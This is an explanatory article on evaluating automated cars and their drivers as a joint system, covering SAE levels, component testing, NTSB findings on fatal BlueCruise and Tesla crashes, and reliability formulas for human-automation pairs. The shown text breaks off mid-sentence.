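# Evaluating Automated Driving as a Joint Human-Machine System

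## What does it mean to evaluate the car and the driver together?

Driving automation is hardware and software that steers a car, controls its speed, or does both for long stretches. Most cars that have it still depend on a person, who may have to watch the road throughout, take over when prompted, or respond to the car's queries remotely. To measure how safe such a car is, evaluators must first decide whether to assess the car alone or the car and the person together.

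Evaluating the car and the driver together means treating them as one system with a single count of failures, and measuring how often the two of them together hit something. A tester can also score each separately, by measuring how many pedestrians the software detects, or how long the driver looks away from the road and how quickly they brake. Good scores for the software and the driver do not guarantee a good score for the pair. A driver who brakes quickly in a simulator may be looking at a phone on the motorway because the software has worked so well for the past month.

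### Effectiveness and reliability

A good score for the car and driver together can mean that they are reliable. Reliability is how often the joint system fails per mile, per hour or per demand, where a demand is an occasion that calls for a response, such as a stopped truck in the lane. The choice of denominator matters because a thousand miles of empty motorway may contain almost no demands, so a pair can have a low failure rate per mile and still handle demands poorly.

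Effectiveness is a comparison. It asks whether the joint system drives more safely than the same person would without the automation. If $r_{\text{joint}}$ is the crash rate of the pair and $r_{\text{alone}}$ the rate of the same driver on the same roads unaided, then one natural measure is

$$E = 1 - \frac{r_{\text{joint}}}{r_{\text{alone}}}$$

which is positive when the automation helps and negative when it hurts.

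A driver and automation can be reliable together without the automation being effective. Suppose a driver would crash once in 500,000 miles alone and once in 400,000 with the automation. At 13,000 miles a year, the rate with the automation is one crash in about thirty years, which most people would call reliable. But the automation has made this driver's crashes 25% more frequent, so $E$ is 1 − 1.25, or −0.25. Conversely, a pair that fails fairly often may still be effective if the person, such as a drowsy driver at the end of a night shift, would have done worse alone.

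$r_{\text{alone}}$ is hard to measure because nobody can observe it for trips on which the automation was running. Researchers have to estimate it from other trips or other drivers, which may not be comparable because people tend to switch the automation on where driving is easy anyway. Reliability concerns events that did happen, but it is also hard to calculate from separate data on the car and the driver. The joint failure rate is the rate of automation failures multiplied by the chance that the person fails to correct one, and that chance depends on how the person behaves with that particular automation.

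### Who steers, who watches, who rescues

The person's expected role depends on the level of automation. The usual scheme is the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering society SAE International wrote with the International Organization for Standardization. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a human could drive). The division of labour is most interesting at levels 2, 3 and 4.

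| | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Rescues the situation | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Car | Driver, at all times | Driver, perhaps with no warning | Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro, California |
| Level 3 | Car | Car | Person, when the car issues a request | Arcfox Alpha S pilot fleet, Beijing |
| Level 4 | Car | Car | Car, by bringing itself to a safe stop | Driverless service on the Las Vegas Strip |

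At Level 2 the car steers and controls speed, but it can recognise only some of the events on the road, so the driver has to look out for the rest. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, Mercedes-Benz is starting an early-access programme in selected California cities in December 2026 for MB.Drive Assist Pro, which drives from one address to another under the driver's supervision. Ford's BlueCruise, the hands-free system that was engaged during two fatal crashes in 2024, is also Level 2. Level 2 is the mass-market level, and in China 70.5 percent of new passenger cars had Level 2 functions by July, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

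At Level 3, the car does all the driving within set conditions, called its operational design domain (for example, a motorway below a certain speed), and the person may look away. When the car nears the limits of those conditions or detects a fault, it must issue a takeover request early enough for the person to respond. SAE International also expects the person to react to an evident mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part, even if the car issues no request.

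Examples of Level 3 systems have become harder to find. Mercedes used to sell one, Drive Pilot, but Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* described it as temporarily scrapped. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes is instead fitting a Level 2 system in the revised S-Class for the US market while it works on a faster Level 3 one. BMW, whose system worked on motorways up to 60 km/h, apparently made the same choice. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes both companies' decisions to few usable scenarios and high cost. China is slowly moving the other way. Regulators there approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, and by mid-October 2026 one of them, the Arcfox Alpha S, had covered more than 150,000 km as a pilot fleet on designated routes, including an airport expressway in Beijing. Volkswagen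 has a Level 3 permit in Hefei, but it covers road tests and not sales, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026).

At Level 4, if something breaks or the car is about to leave its permitted conditions, it must also bring itself to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, typically a stop in a sensible place. A passenger can sleep through this. Such cars carry paying customers in several cities, and Walford's December 2026 column describes a fully driverless service newly open on the Las Vegas Strip.

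These levels describe who is supposed to do what. SAE International specifies that a role is what someone is expected to do, "not necessarily" what they actually do, so a driver who has stopped monitoring the road still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. The manufacturer assigns the level, and an outsider cannot work it out by watching the car. The self-driving safety engineer Koopman observes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver (a trained employee who intervenes when it errs) can look identical from the pavement to a Level 2 car with its owner at the wheel. People are routinely involved even at Level 4. Remote staff tell the car what colour a traffic light is, and crews free stuck vehicles. Koopman concludes from this in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that the level reveals very little about how human operators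 take part. An evaluator therefore has to measure separately whether anyone performs the roles the level assigns.

### Scoring one part at a time

Most testing does not include that measurement. Component evaluation tests one part on its own, such as the object detector, the automatic brakes or the camera that watches the driver.

Detection accuracy is the most familiar kind. People mark every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a large set of recorded images, engineers run the software on the same images, and a program compares the software's detections with the human marks. Recall is the share of real objects that the software found. Precision is the share of its reported objects that were really there. If the images contain 1,000 pedestrians and the software reports 980, of which 950 are real, recall is 95 percent and precision is about 97 percent.

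Such a score counts all misses equally unless someone weights them. A pedestrian far off on the pavement counts as much as one stepping off the kerb, and a miss lasting a single frame, which is usually harmless, may count as much as one frame of a three-second miss, which isn't. The score also contains no information about the driver, who quite possibly would not have seen the other 50 pedestrians if they wore dark clothes at night.

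Track tests of automatic emergency braking come closer to driving. A test car heads for a soft dummy of a vehicle or a pedestrian at a fixed speed, nobody touches the brake, and instruments record whether the car stopped and, if it didn't, how fast it was going at impact. Testers then repeat the run at other speeds. Nobody brakes because the test is meant to measure the car alone, so it can't show whether owners who trust the brakes follow the car in front more closely. A high score also doesn't carry over to supervised automation. SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking out of its levels of driving automation because the system steps in only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role, whereas a car that steers itself for an hour does change what the driver is doing, however well it brakes.

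Disengagement rates are a poor measure of how well a car and driver work together, even though they involve both. A company sends out test cars with safety drivers, counts how often a driver takes over or the automation switches itself off, and divides by the miles driven. The count includes unnecessary takeovers by nervous drivers and excludes every software error that the driver failed to notice. Suppose the software makes ten dangerous errors in 10,000 miles. An alert safety driver catches all ten, and the company records ten disengagements. A tired driver catches six, so the company records a rate 40 percent lower even though four dangerous errors went uncaught. Companies also choose their own routes and may differ on what counts as a disengagement, so comparing their rates can mean very little. The rates also come from trained employees on shift rather than ordinary owners.

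Component tests are still useful, partly because they are repeatable. Engineers can run last month's software and this month's on the same images overnight and attribute any difference in results to the software. Tests with drivers are much harder to repeat because drivers differ from one another and learn during the experiment, and researchers cannot surprise the same driver twice in quite the same way. Component tests are also cheap, and testing with a dummy on a track puts no one in danger.

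The main advantage of component tests is that they show which part to fix. An engineer can't tell from the joint system's crash rate, however accurate, whether to work on the camera, the warning sound or the brakes. When people blame a Level 2 crash on an inattentive driver, Koopman asks two questions about components, whether the driver monitoring system detected the inattention and whether its alert made the car do anything to reduce the risk. In some cases, a component test is almost enough by itself. If a car swerves faster than an ordinary person can correct, the driver's skill and attention hardly matter, and Koopman classes the swerve as a design defect for which no supervising driver should be held responsible.

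Everywhere else the person's response is part of the outcome, and a test without the person has to assume one.

### Where the idea of a joint unit comes from

The argument against making that assumption is older than self-driving cars. The psychologist Bainbridge made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about chemical and power plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable. Such a designer will automate whatever can be automated and leave the operator "to do the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate," which are the hard ones. The operator loses the easy work that kept them practised, and physical skills fade without use. Yet the operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, and so needs to be more skilled than average just when lack of practice has made them less skilled.

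Drawing on vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge holds that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert the supervisor instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Supervisors also lose their knowledge of the situation. Operators on manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor called on suddenly has had no time to do this.

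Bainbridge's paper is a short argument with few data of its own, and it concerns plants, whose operators often have minutes to respond. Drivers can have much less time, which if anything makes the problem worse for cars. Bainbridge thought that failures unfolding within seconds and without warning required a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not, in her view, be built. She also reports an experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help than without, which is a negative effectiveness in the terms used above. Operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

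Koopman applies this argument to driving with a hypothetical case. A driver whose car stops at only half of all stop signs stays ready to brake at each one, but after the car has stopped correctly at 999 in a row, the driver has learned to ignore stop signs, and then the car runs the thousandth. Improving the component has weakened the human check on it. The car and driver together become safer only if errors fall faster than the driver's readiness does, which the thought experiment can't settle. But it does show why a better score on the stop-sign detector is insufficient evidence that the pair is safer.

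*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers in the field tend to treat human variability as a liability to remove or control, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. This counters a one-sided reading of Bainbridge in which the person is merely the weak link. People improvise around gaps in the design, so a fair evaluation has to count the crashes they prevent as well as the ones they cause.

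Around the time of Bainbridge's paper, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods were developing a more general version of the idea, while their field was still responding to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They set it out most fully in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (Hollnagel and Woods, 2005). They define a cognitive system as a person or an intelligent device. A joint cognitive system, in Sanderson's (2017) account of their definition in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, combines a cognitive system with others, or with the objects and rules it uses in its work. A driver, a lane-keeping system and the traffic code would together qualify, so their unit is somewhat broader than the person-plus-automation meant here. Woods also makes the strong claim that people, their tools and the world they act in cannot be studied separately and then put together afterwards. Evidence has to come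 from qualified people dealing with realistic demands, using tools like their own.

Taken literally, that claim goes too far for cars. An engineer can learn that low sun blinds a camera without putting anyone in the driver's seat, and the finding still holds when someone is driving. The claim is much more persuasive for drivers. How attentively people monitor a car depends on how it has behaved so far, so a figure for attention from ordinary driving, or from a different system, may not transfer. Some failures can't be attributed to the car or the driver alone. In one study of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car ahead, up to a third of drivers had at some point forgotten whether it was on, though the cruise control was not broken and forgetting a setting is not a defect of eyesight or reflexes.

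That finding appears in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaikh and Krishnan, 2013), which argues that reliable electronics are not enough to guarantee safety and tries to test the vehicle and driver together by computation. Shaikh and Krishnan wrote the vehicle, the driver and the road as three linked models, with the vehicle's control rule fitting into a dozen lines of code. They then used a model checker, a tool that searches every state a program can reach within a set number of steps, to look for any state in which the combination broke a safety rule. Their case was a convoy under adaptive cruise control whose drivers get tired, which lengthens their reaction times and stopping distances. Finding a violation proves that the modelled system is unsafe, but finding none shows that it is safe only up to the step limit, and only if the driver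 model is right. Shaikh and Krishnan did not validate the driver model. They had found no experiment that showed how hours at the wheel and difficult terrain combine into fatigue, so they made the checker try several candidate formulas.

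## How can a car crash when its parts work as designed?

Shaikh and Krishnan had to guess how a tired driver behaves. After a real crash, investigators can sometimes recover records of where the driver was looking, what the sensors had detected and whether anyone touched the brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained such records from two crashes that happened eight days apart in 2024. It reported its findings on both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The NTSB determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it does not assign legal blame.

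In each crash, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary car at night at over 70 mph. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. Three people died, none of them in the Fords.

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. On motorways that Ford has approved, drivers may take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph, but as with any Level 2 system, they must keep watching the road. The car also has automatic emergency braking, a forward collision warning, and a driver monitoring system that uses a camera on the steering column to judge where the driver is looking and issues alerts. For the car to hit something, the cruise control, the emergency brakes and the driver must all miss it, and the monitoring system must fail to bring the driver's attention back.

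### San Antonio: the brakes

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and the Honda's driver died. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times Texas's legal limit for driving.

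The road was straight, dry and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, which the Ford took about 12 seconds to cover.

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is doing more than 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and such mistakes become more likely at the long ranges that matter at high speed. Ford reasonably did not want its cars braking suddenly for an overpass with traffic close behind, which could cause a crash. But this design meant that the cruise control would not slow for the Honda at 74.7 mph.

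Emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it needs high confidence from the radar and forward camera together before it acts, because a false alarm means slamming on the brakes. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary car at high speed in the dark. The Mach-E had done well in the main braking tests, but the fastest test with a stopped car ahead was at about 50 mph. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond the system's capabilities.

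An owner would have had trouble finding this out, because the manual gave the car's own top speed as the upper limit for detecting other vehicles, including stationary ones. It warned that detection of vehicles without tail lights was limited at night, but it didn't mention the 65 mph rule for cruise control. The brakes worked as designed, but Ford's manual arguably described them incorrectly.

One part did malfunction, a module that should have saved the sensor readings and the forward camera's images but recorded nothing. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police footage showed its hazard lights flashing after the crash. Data from another module show that emergency braking was switched on but never triggered. Nobody knows whether the radar or the camera detected the Honda, so the explanation of the San Antonio crash relies on Ford's general account of its sensors and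 on the better data from the second crash.

To the driver, this was a silent failure, meaning the automation missed something and gave no warning, so he had to notice it himself.

### San Antonio: the missing alert

The monitoring camera is meant to ensure that the driver is in a position to notice. In Ford's system, the car issues an alert when the driver has looked away from the road for 5 seconds straight. The alert is normally a message on the instrument panel with a chime, but if the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the message appears alone and the chime follows 3 seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally it slows to about 6 mph or stops. The timer resets whenever the camera registers the driver's eyes on the windscreen for as little as 0.2 seconds.

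The camera's own record of the last 5 seconds in San Antonio shows how this rule played out.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looks at | Length of look | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | Running |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | Back to zero |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | Reaches 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | Back to zero |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | Reaches 1.0 s |
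| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | Back to zero |

The first look at the screen may have started before the recording did, but it cannot have lasted 5 seconds or an alert would have followed. After that the timer never got a third of the way. The driver spent 4 of the 5 seconds looking at the screen, and the system logged him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. (The NTSB gives a total of 0.4 seconds of forward looking in an earlier passage, but the itemised list in its analysis, used here, adds up to 1 second.)

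Under the same rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 without ever hearing a chime. Their eyes would be off the road 96 percent of the time, and at 75 mph the car would travel more than 500 feet during each look away.

The camera alerted the San Antonio driver twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. Including these periods and his final glances, investigators estimated that he had his eyes off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, limits repeated glances away from the road to a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and the count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds.

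A stricter timer might have saved the Honda's driver, but the second alert gives reason for doubt. When it sounded, the Honda was roughly 880 feet ahead on a straight, lit road. The alert clears only when the camera detects that the driver's eyes have returned to the road, and no alert was active in the last 5 seconds before the crash. The driver of the automated car must therefore have looked up in between, with the Honda in view, before he went back to the screen.

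The most likely reason is that a brief look wasn't enough. At that distance a stopped car and a moving one look much alike, and a driver tells them apart mainly by how quickly the image grows, which takes time to see. He also wouldn't have expected a stopped car on a nearly empty motorway late in the evening. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people missed 57 percent of the hazards in short driving clips where hazards were rare. The more useful change may therefore be to the reset, since a driver who has to look at the road for two full seconds is much more likely to notice that the car ahead isn't moving.

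### Philadelphia: eyes forward, on a phone

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a Toyota Prius was stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Police said that it had broken down and that the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had pulled up behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman driving another Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph. The crash killed the Elantra's driver, who was getting out of the car, and the Prius's driver, who was standing beside the cars.

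This time the module that had failed in San Antonio kept its data, though Ford had designed it to save only the last 2 seconds before a crash. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds the radar and camera were tracking a moving vehicle, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds they registered no vehicle. The Elantra appeared in the data at 0.4 seconds, about 50 feet away, with a confidence score of 0, and emergency braking requires a 5. The car requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help, and the data don't show whether it sounded.

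The crash happened in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and the driver's speed left her much less time to react. A bend and a slight crest limited her view, but she could have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet away with nothing in between. That is about 5 seconds at 71 mph and nearly 8 seconds at 45. The Genesis probably blocked her view for part of that time, but the recording is too short to show for how long. She told police that she had been driving no faster than 64 mph.

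Ford sells a feature, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, that could have slowed the car. It reads speed limits from signs and a map and adjusts the car's speed to match. But BlueCruise works without it, and drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB inferred that the feature was off, because with a 45 mph limit it would have held the car to 65. This assumes the camera had read the work-zone signs, which were clearly visible. The car's map still had the old limit of 55. If the car was using that limit, the feature could have allowed up to 75 mph, enough to permit the speed she was driving. No module in the car records whether the feature is on, so nobody can check the NTSB's inference.

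The monitoring camera classified the driver, with high confidence, as looking at the road throughout the last 5 seconds before the crash. A still image from the same camera, taken 2 seconds before the crash, shows her upright and facing forward with both eyes open. At the top edge of the image, her left hand is holding a dark object with a straight lower edge and rounded corners that looks like a phone.

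Investigators tested whether the camera system could have recorded a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road. At a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, they sat a volunteer in an identical car and adjusted the seat and wheel until the camera's live picture matched the one from the crash. The volunteer then looked at a series of marked points while the system estimated where he was looking. When he looked at a marker on top of the steering wheel, the system correctly placed his gaze on the instruments. When he looked at a phone held in the same position, either upright or sideways, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

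The camera sits on the steering column, points at the driver's face, and estimates the direction of the eyes. The area between the top of the wheel and the windscreen is outside its view. A phone held there is almost in line with the road, so looking at the phone can register as looking at the road.

The test used only one person, in a parked car, and he was 3 inches taller than the driver. It shows that she could have looked at a phone without setting off an alert, but whether she did is less certain. Phone records rule out a call or text at the moment of the crash but would not show other apps, and neither the police nor the NTSB got into the phone. The NTSB calls phone use likely, partly because she did not react to a car she was supposedly looking at. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, she had also received an alert for looking away, and she received none after that. If she then raised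 the phone to stop the alerts, the alert changed where she held it but did not improve her attention.

She had also been drinking. Investigators used a hospital blood test taken three and a half hours later to estimate that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre. Pennsylvania's legal limit was 0.08. Another test found the active compound of cannabis, but at a level that could have come from recent use or, in a frequent user, from much earlier use.

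The monitoring camera could not have caught this because Ford designed it to detect only distraction. The car has a separate feature that detects drowsy or inattentive drivers from irregularities in their steering, but it works only when the driver is steering. When BlueCruise took over the steering, it therefore removed the one signal from which the car might have detected that its driver was unfit.

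### How far does the driver explain it?

The NTSB listed the driver first among the causes of both crashes. It determined that the probable cause in San Antonio was the driver's failure to respond to the Honda because of distraction, likely by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to overreliance, which means trusting the automation beyond what it can do and monitoring it too little. The contributing factors it listed were the inability of the car's systems to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane.

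The agency attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone. It again traced the distraction to overreliance on the system and misuse of it. Driving about 27 mph over the limit contributed, as did Ford's failure to tie its speed-limiting feature properly to BlueCruise. The agency's findings fault the monitoring camera in both crashes, but neither statement of cause includes it.

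In its response, which Shepardson covered for Reuters on the day of the NTSB's hearing, Ford noted that alcohol had impaired the driver in one of the two crashes and promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration".

Ford has a point about the Philadelphia crash. Data the car sent to Ford show that it was going 77 mph less than two minutes before the crash, when BlueCruise was on standby and not yet steering. So the driver was already speeding, and had already been drinking, before the automation took over the steering. A drunk driver with a phone at that speed might well have hit the Elantra in any car. Still, she seems to have had both hands at her phone on a bend, which is hard to keep up in a car that doesn't steer itself.

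Police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver at the scene of the San Antonio crash, though nobody tested his blood. He had owned the car since it was new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and he had no crashes on his record. None of his final looks at the screen lasted as long as 2 seconds, the maximum in US government guidelines for the design of in-car devices. He was looking at Ford's built-in screen for directions he needed. Together, these ordinary glances were dangerous, but Ford's system had no way to score a sequence of glances.

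The NTSB inferred from his glances, the earlier alerts and his evident familiarity with BlueCruise that he relied on it too much. He declined, through his lawyer, to speak with investigators, and he told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". People also look at navigation screens when driving by hand, and the glance record can't show whether he would have looked less without BlueCruise. Evidence on that question has to come from studies that compare drivers with and without automation, several of which found longer looks away with it.

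In each crash, another driver had just met the same obstacle and missed it, which is the nearest thing to a comparison in the crashes themselves. In San Antonio, a woman in a Chevrolet Cruze, which had no cruise control, came upon the Honda at 65 to 70 mph and moved quickly into the right lane. In her mirror, she then saw the Ford hit the Honda, by her own estimates 5 to 15 seconds later. In Philadelphia, the driver of the Genesis swerved clear but lost control and hit the barriers, though she was unhurt. The NTSB reasonably takes the Chevrolet as evidence that an attentive driver had time to act. But two drivers are too few to estimate how often others would have avoided the obstacles, and one of the two crashed anyway. The San Antonio site also wasn't easy for drivers in general, since Texas had recorded 68 crashes in about five years on the 1,300 feet of motorway leading up to it.

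The driver's inattention seems to have been necessary for the San Antonio crash but far from sufficient. If he had glanced at the screen in the same way on an empty lane, or behind a moving car that the cruise control could follow, he would not have crashed. The sensors' blind spot would also have been harmless with an attentive driver. The two weaknesses tend to occur together, because the sensors are worst at recognising a stopped car on a fast, quiet motorway at night, which is also where a driver least expects one.

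The NTSB also criticized parts of the design other than the camera. Drivers can switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise. They can also use BlueCruise without the speed-limiting feature, which itself allows drivers to exceed the limit by 20 mph. The hands-free mode stays available in work zones with reduced limits. The NTSB recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and choose tolerances that prevent excessive speeding. It also asked for a camera system that adds up short glances, distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road, and alerts drivers sooner.

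Requiring emergency braking would have made no difference, because it was already on in both cars. A tighter speed tolerance would have done little in San Antonio, where the car was 5 mph over the limit. It might have mattered a great deal in Philadelphia, because 45 mph is within the range of speeds at which the Mach-E had performed well in tests. Adding up the driver's glances addresses the problem in the San Antonio crash, and recognising a phone addresses the one in Philadelphia.

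Stronger automatic emergency braking would have helped in both crashes. A federal rule that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 requires these systems to avoid hitting a stopped car at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least to activate at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if a car traveling at 74 mph began to brake hard 146 feet from an obstacle, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. One estimate from US crash data puts the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent at 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39 mph.

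BlueCruise had scored well against its competitors with both of the American organisations that rate such systems. The NTSB praised Ford for confining the hands-free mode to approved roads and for watching the driver's eyes, whereas some other makers had relied on a steering-wheel sensor. Ford has since updated the system, but Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said at the hearing that both crashes would still have happened with the newer version, as Shepardson reported.

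### Katy: the driver overrides the car

In Katy, Texas, a Tesla Model 3 was apparently doing what it should until the driver intervened. At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, it left a residential street and crashed into a house, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The crash killed a 76-year-old woman inside. TTNews reported that the driver, a 44-year-old man alone in the car, told police he had the self-driving software turned on.

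He was right that the system had been on. It was Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, changes lanes and obeys traffic signals but, like BlueCruise, requires an attentive driver. The NTSB's preliminary findings, based on data recovered from the car, are that the driver engaged the system and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* that the car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a road with a 30 mph limit. This matched what Tesla had announced four days after the crash, as the local news site Covering Katy pointed out.

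According to the preliminary findings, the software did not choose that speed. Unless those findings are revised, the Katy crash is not a case of self-driving software speeding out of its passenger's control.

The pedal data don't show why the driver pressed the pedal. He may have meant to speed up, hit the wrong pedal while trying to brake, believed the car would keep itself safe whatever he did, or had a medical problem, and the data would look the same in every case. Court documents put the override seconds before the crash, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). That left little time to notice and correct a mistake, but the timing is equally consistent with a deliberate act. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. The charge is only an allegation, but a trial may produce evidence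 about his state of mind.

Why the driver pressed the accelerator matters for evaluating him and the car together. If he floored it deliberately, the automation had little to do with the crash, and he could have done the same in any fast car. If he confused the pedals or misunderstood what the system would do, the time he had spent being driven may have contributed, and the crash, like the BlueCruise ones, was a failure in the interaction between a person and a machine that was working as designed. Testers who scored only the software would record no error in either case.

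The design also raises a question, whatever the driver's motives. Tesla lets the driver's foot override the automation, and Ford's emergency braking also gives way when the driver presses the accelerator. This makes sense when the driver is correcting a software mistake, but in Katy it let a car with a driver-assistance system running reach 70 mph on a residential street.

The NTSB expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*. A finding of probable cause would therefore come between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

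## Can the reliability of the car and of the driver be multiplied?

An investigation like the NTSB's explains how one driver and one car failed together on one night. A carmaker or a regulator wants to know, before the cars go on sale, how often such a pair will fail over the next billion miles. Multiplying the software's failure rate by the rate at which drivers miss things gives the answer only if the driver rate is right for people using that software, and tests of drivers alone don't provide it.

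### The formula

An automation failure is any event in which the car would crash if nobody stepped in. Let $\lambda$ be the number of these failures per mile, and let $m$ be the probability that the driver doesn't correct a failure once it has happened. The joint failure rate is then $\lambda m$. If the software fails once per 10,000 miles and the driver misses 1 failure in 1,000, the car and driver together fail once per 10 million miles.

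Inattention is only part of $m$. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish a supervisor who reacts too late from one who reacts in time but does the wrong thing. Both count towards $m$ because neither corrects the failure.

The product leaves out the harm a driver does when the software was coping. Someone might brake hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind, or press the wrong pedal, which is one possible reading of the Katy crash. If $w$ is the rate of crashes caused by such interventions, the full formula is

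$$r_{\text{joint}} = \lambda m + w$$

A test of the software alone can give a rough value for $\lambda$. A test of drivers alone gives the chance that a person who knows they are driving misses a hazard. But $m$ is the chance that a person misses a hazard this particular software has just mishandled, after weeks or months of watching it work correctly. The habits the driver has formed in that time and the kind of hazard can both change $m$ a great deal.

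### When the software improves

Suppose engineers make the software in the example ten times more reliable, so that it fails once per 100,000 miles. A driver who covers 13,000 miles a year would go from meeting a failure about every nine months to meeting one about every eight years, and would naturally start to look at other things. If the driver then misses 5 failures in 100, the car and driver together fail once per 2 million miles, five times as often as before.

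The improvement pays off only if the driver's miss probability grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate shrinks. Leaving $w$ aside, and writing 1 for the old software and 2 for the new, the break-even condition is

$$\frac{m_2}{m_1} < \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}$$

A tenfold drop in the car's failures can therefore offset a tenfold rise in the driver's miss rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but in the example the miss rate rose fiftyfold.

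If the driver is asleep, the probability of missing a software failure reaches its maximum of 1, and the pair fails exactly as often as the software does. So once the software fails only once per 10 million miles, the pair is at least as safe as it was at the start, whatever the driver does. But that software is a thousand times better than the original. The table shows the steps in between, using invented miss probabilities.

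| Miles per automation failure | Driver misses | Miles per joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 20 | 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 4 | 4 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 2 | 20 million |
| 100 million | All | 100 million |

On these numbers, the pair still crashes more often after a hundredfold improvement in the software than before any improvement. But a driver who would crash once in 500,000 miles unaided would crash a quarter as often with the automation, even in the worst row, provided $w$ is small. Comparing a new version with the old one and comparing it with no automation are separate tests, and the pair can pass one and fail the other.

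### Scenes that are hard for both

Multiplying separate scores for the car and the driver can mislead even if the driver's habits never change. Suppose that 90 percent of the scenes that call for a response are easy and 10 percent are hard. The software and the driver each miss 1 percent of the easy scenes, but the software misses 20 percent of the hard ones and the driver misses 30 percent. Overall, the software misses 2.9 percent and the driver 3.9 percent. Multiplying these overall rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.11 percent.

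The correct calculation multiplies within each kind of scene and then adds:

$$0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.0061$$

Both the software and the driver fail in 0.61 percent of scenes, more than five times the first answer. About 69 percent of the software's misses happen in hard scenes, where the driver is also poor. The driver's chance of missing a scene that the software has already missed is therefore 21 percent, compared with 3.9 percent when the driver was tested alone. Multiplying the software's miss rate of 2.9 percent by 21 percent gives the correct 0.61 percent.

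Reliability engineers describe the gap with a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the idea to specialists who read breast X-rays with the help of software that highlights suspicious features. If the two examine each film separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is

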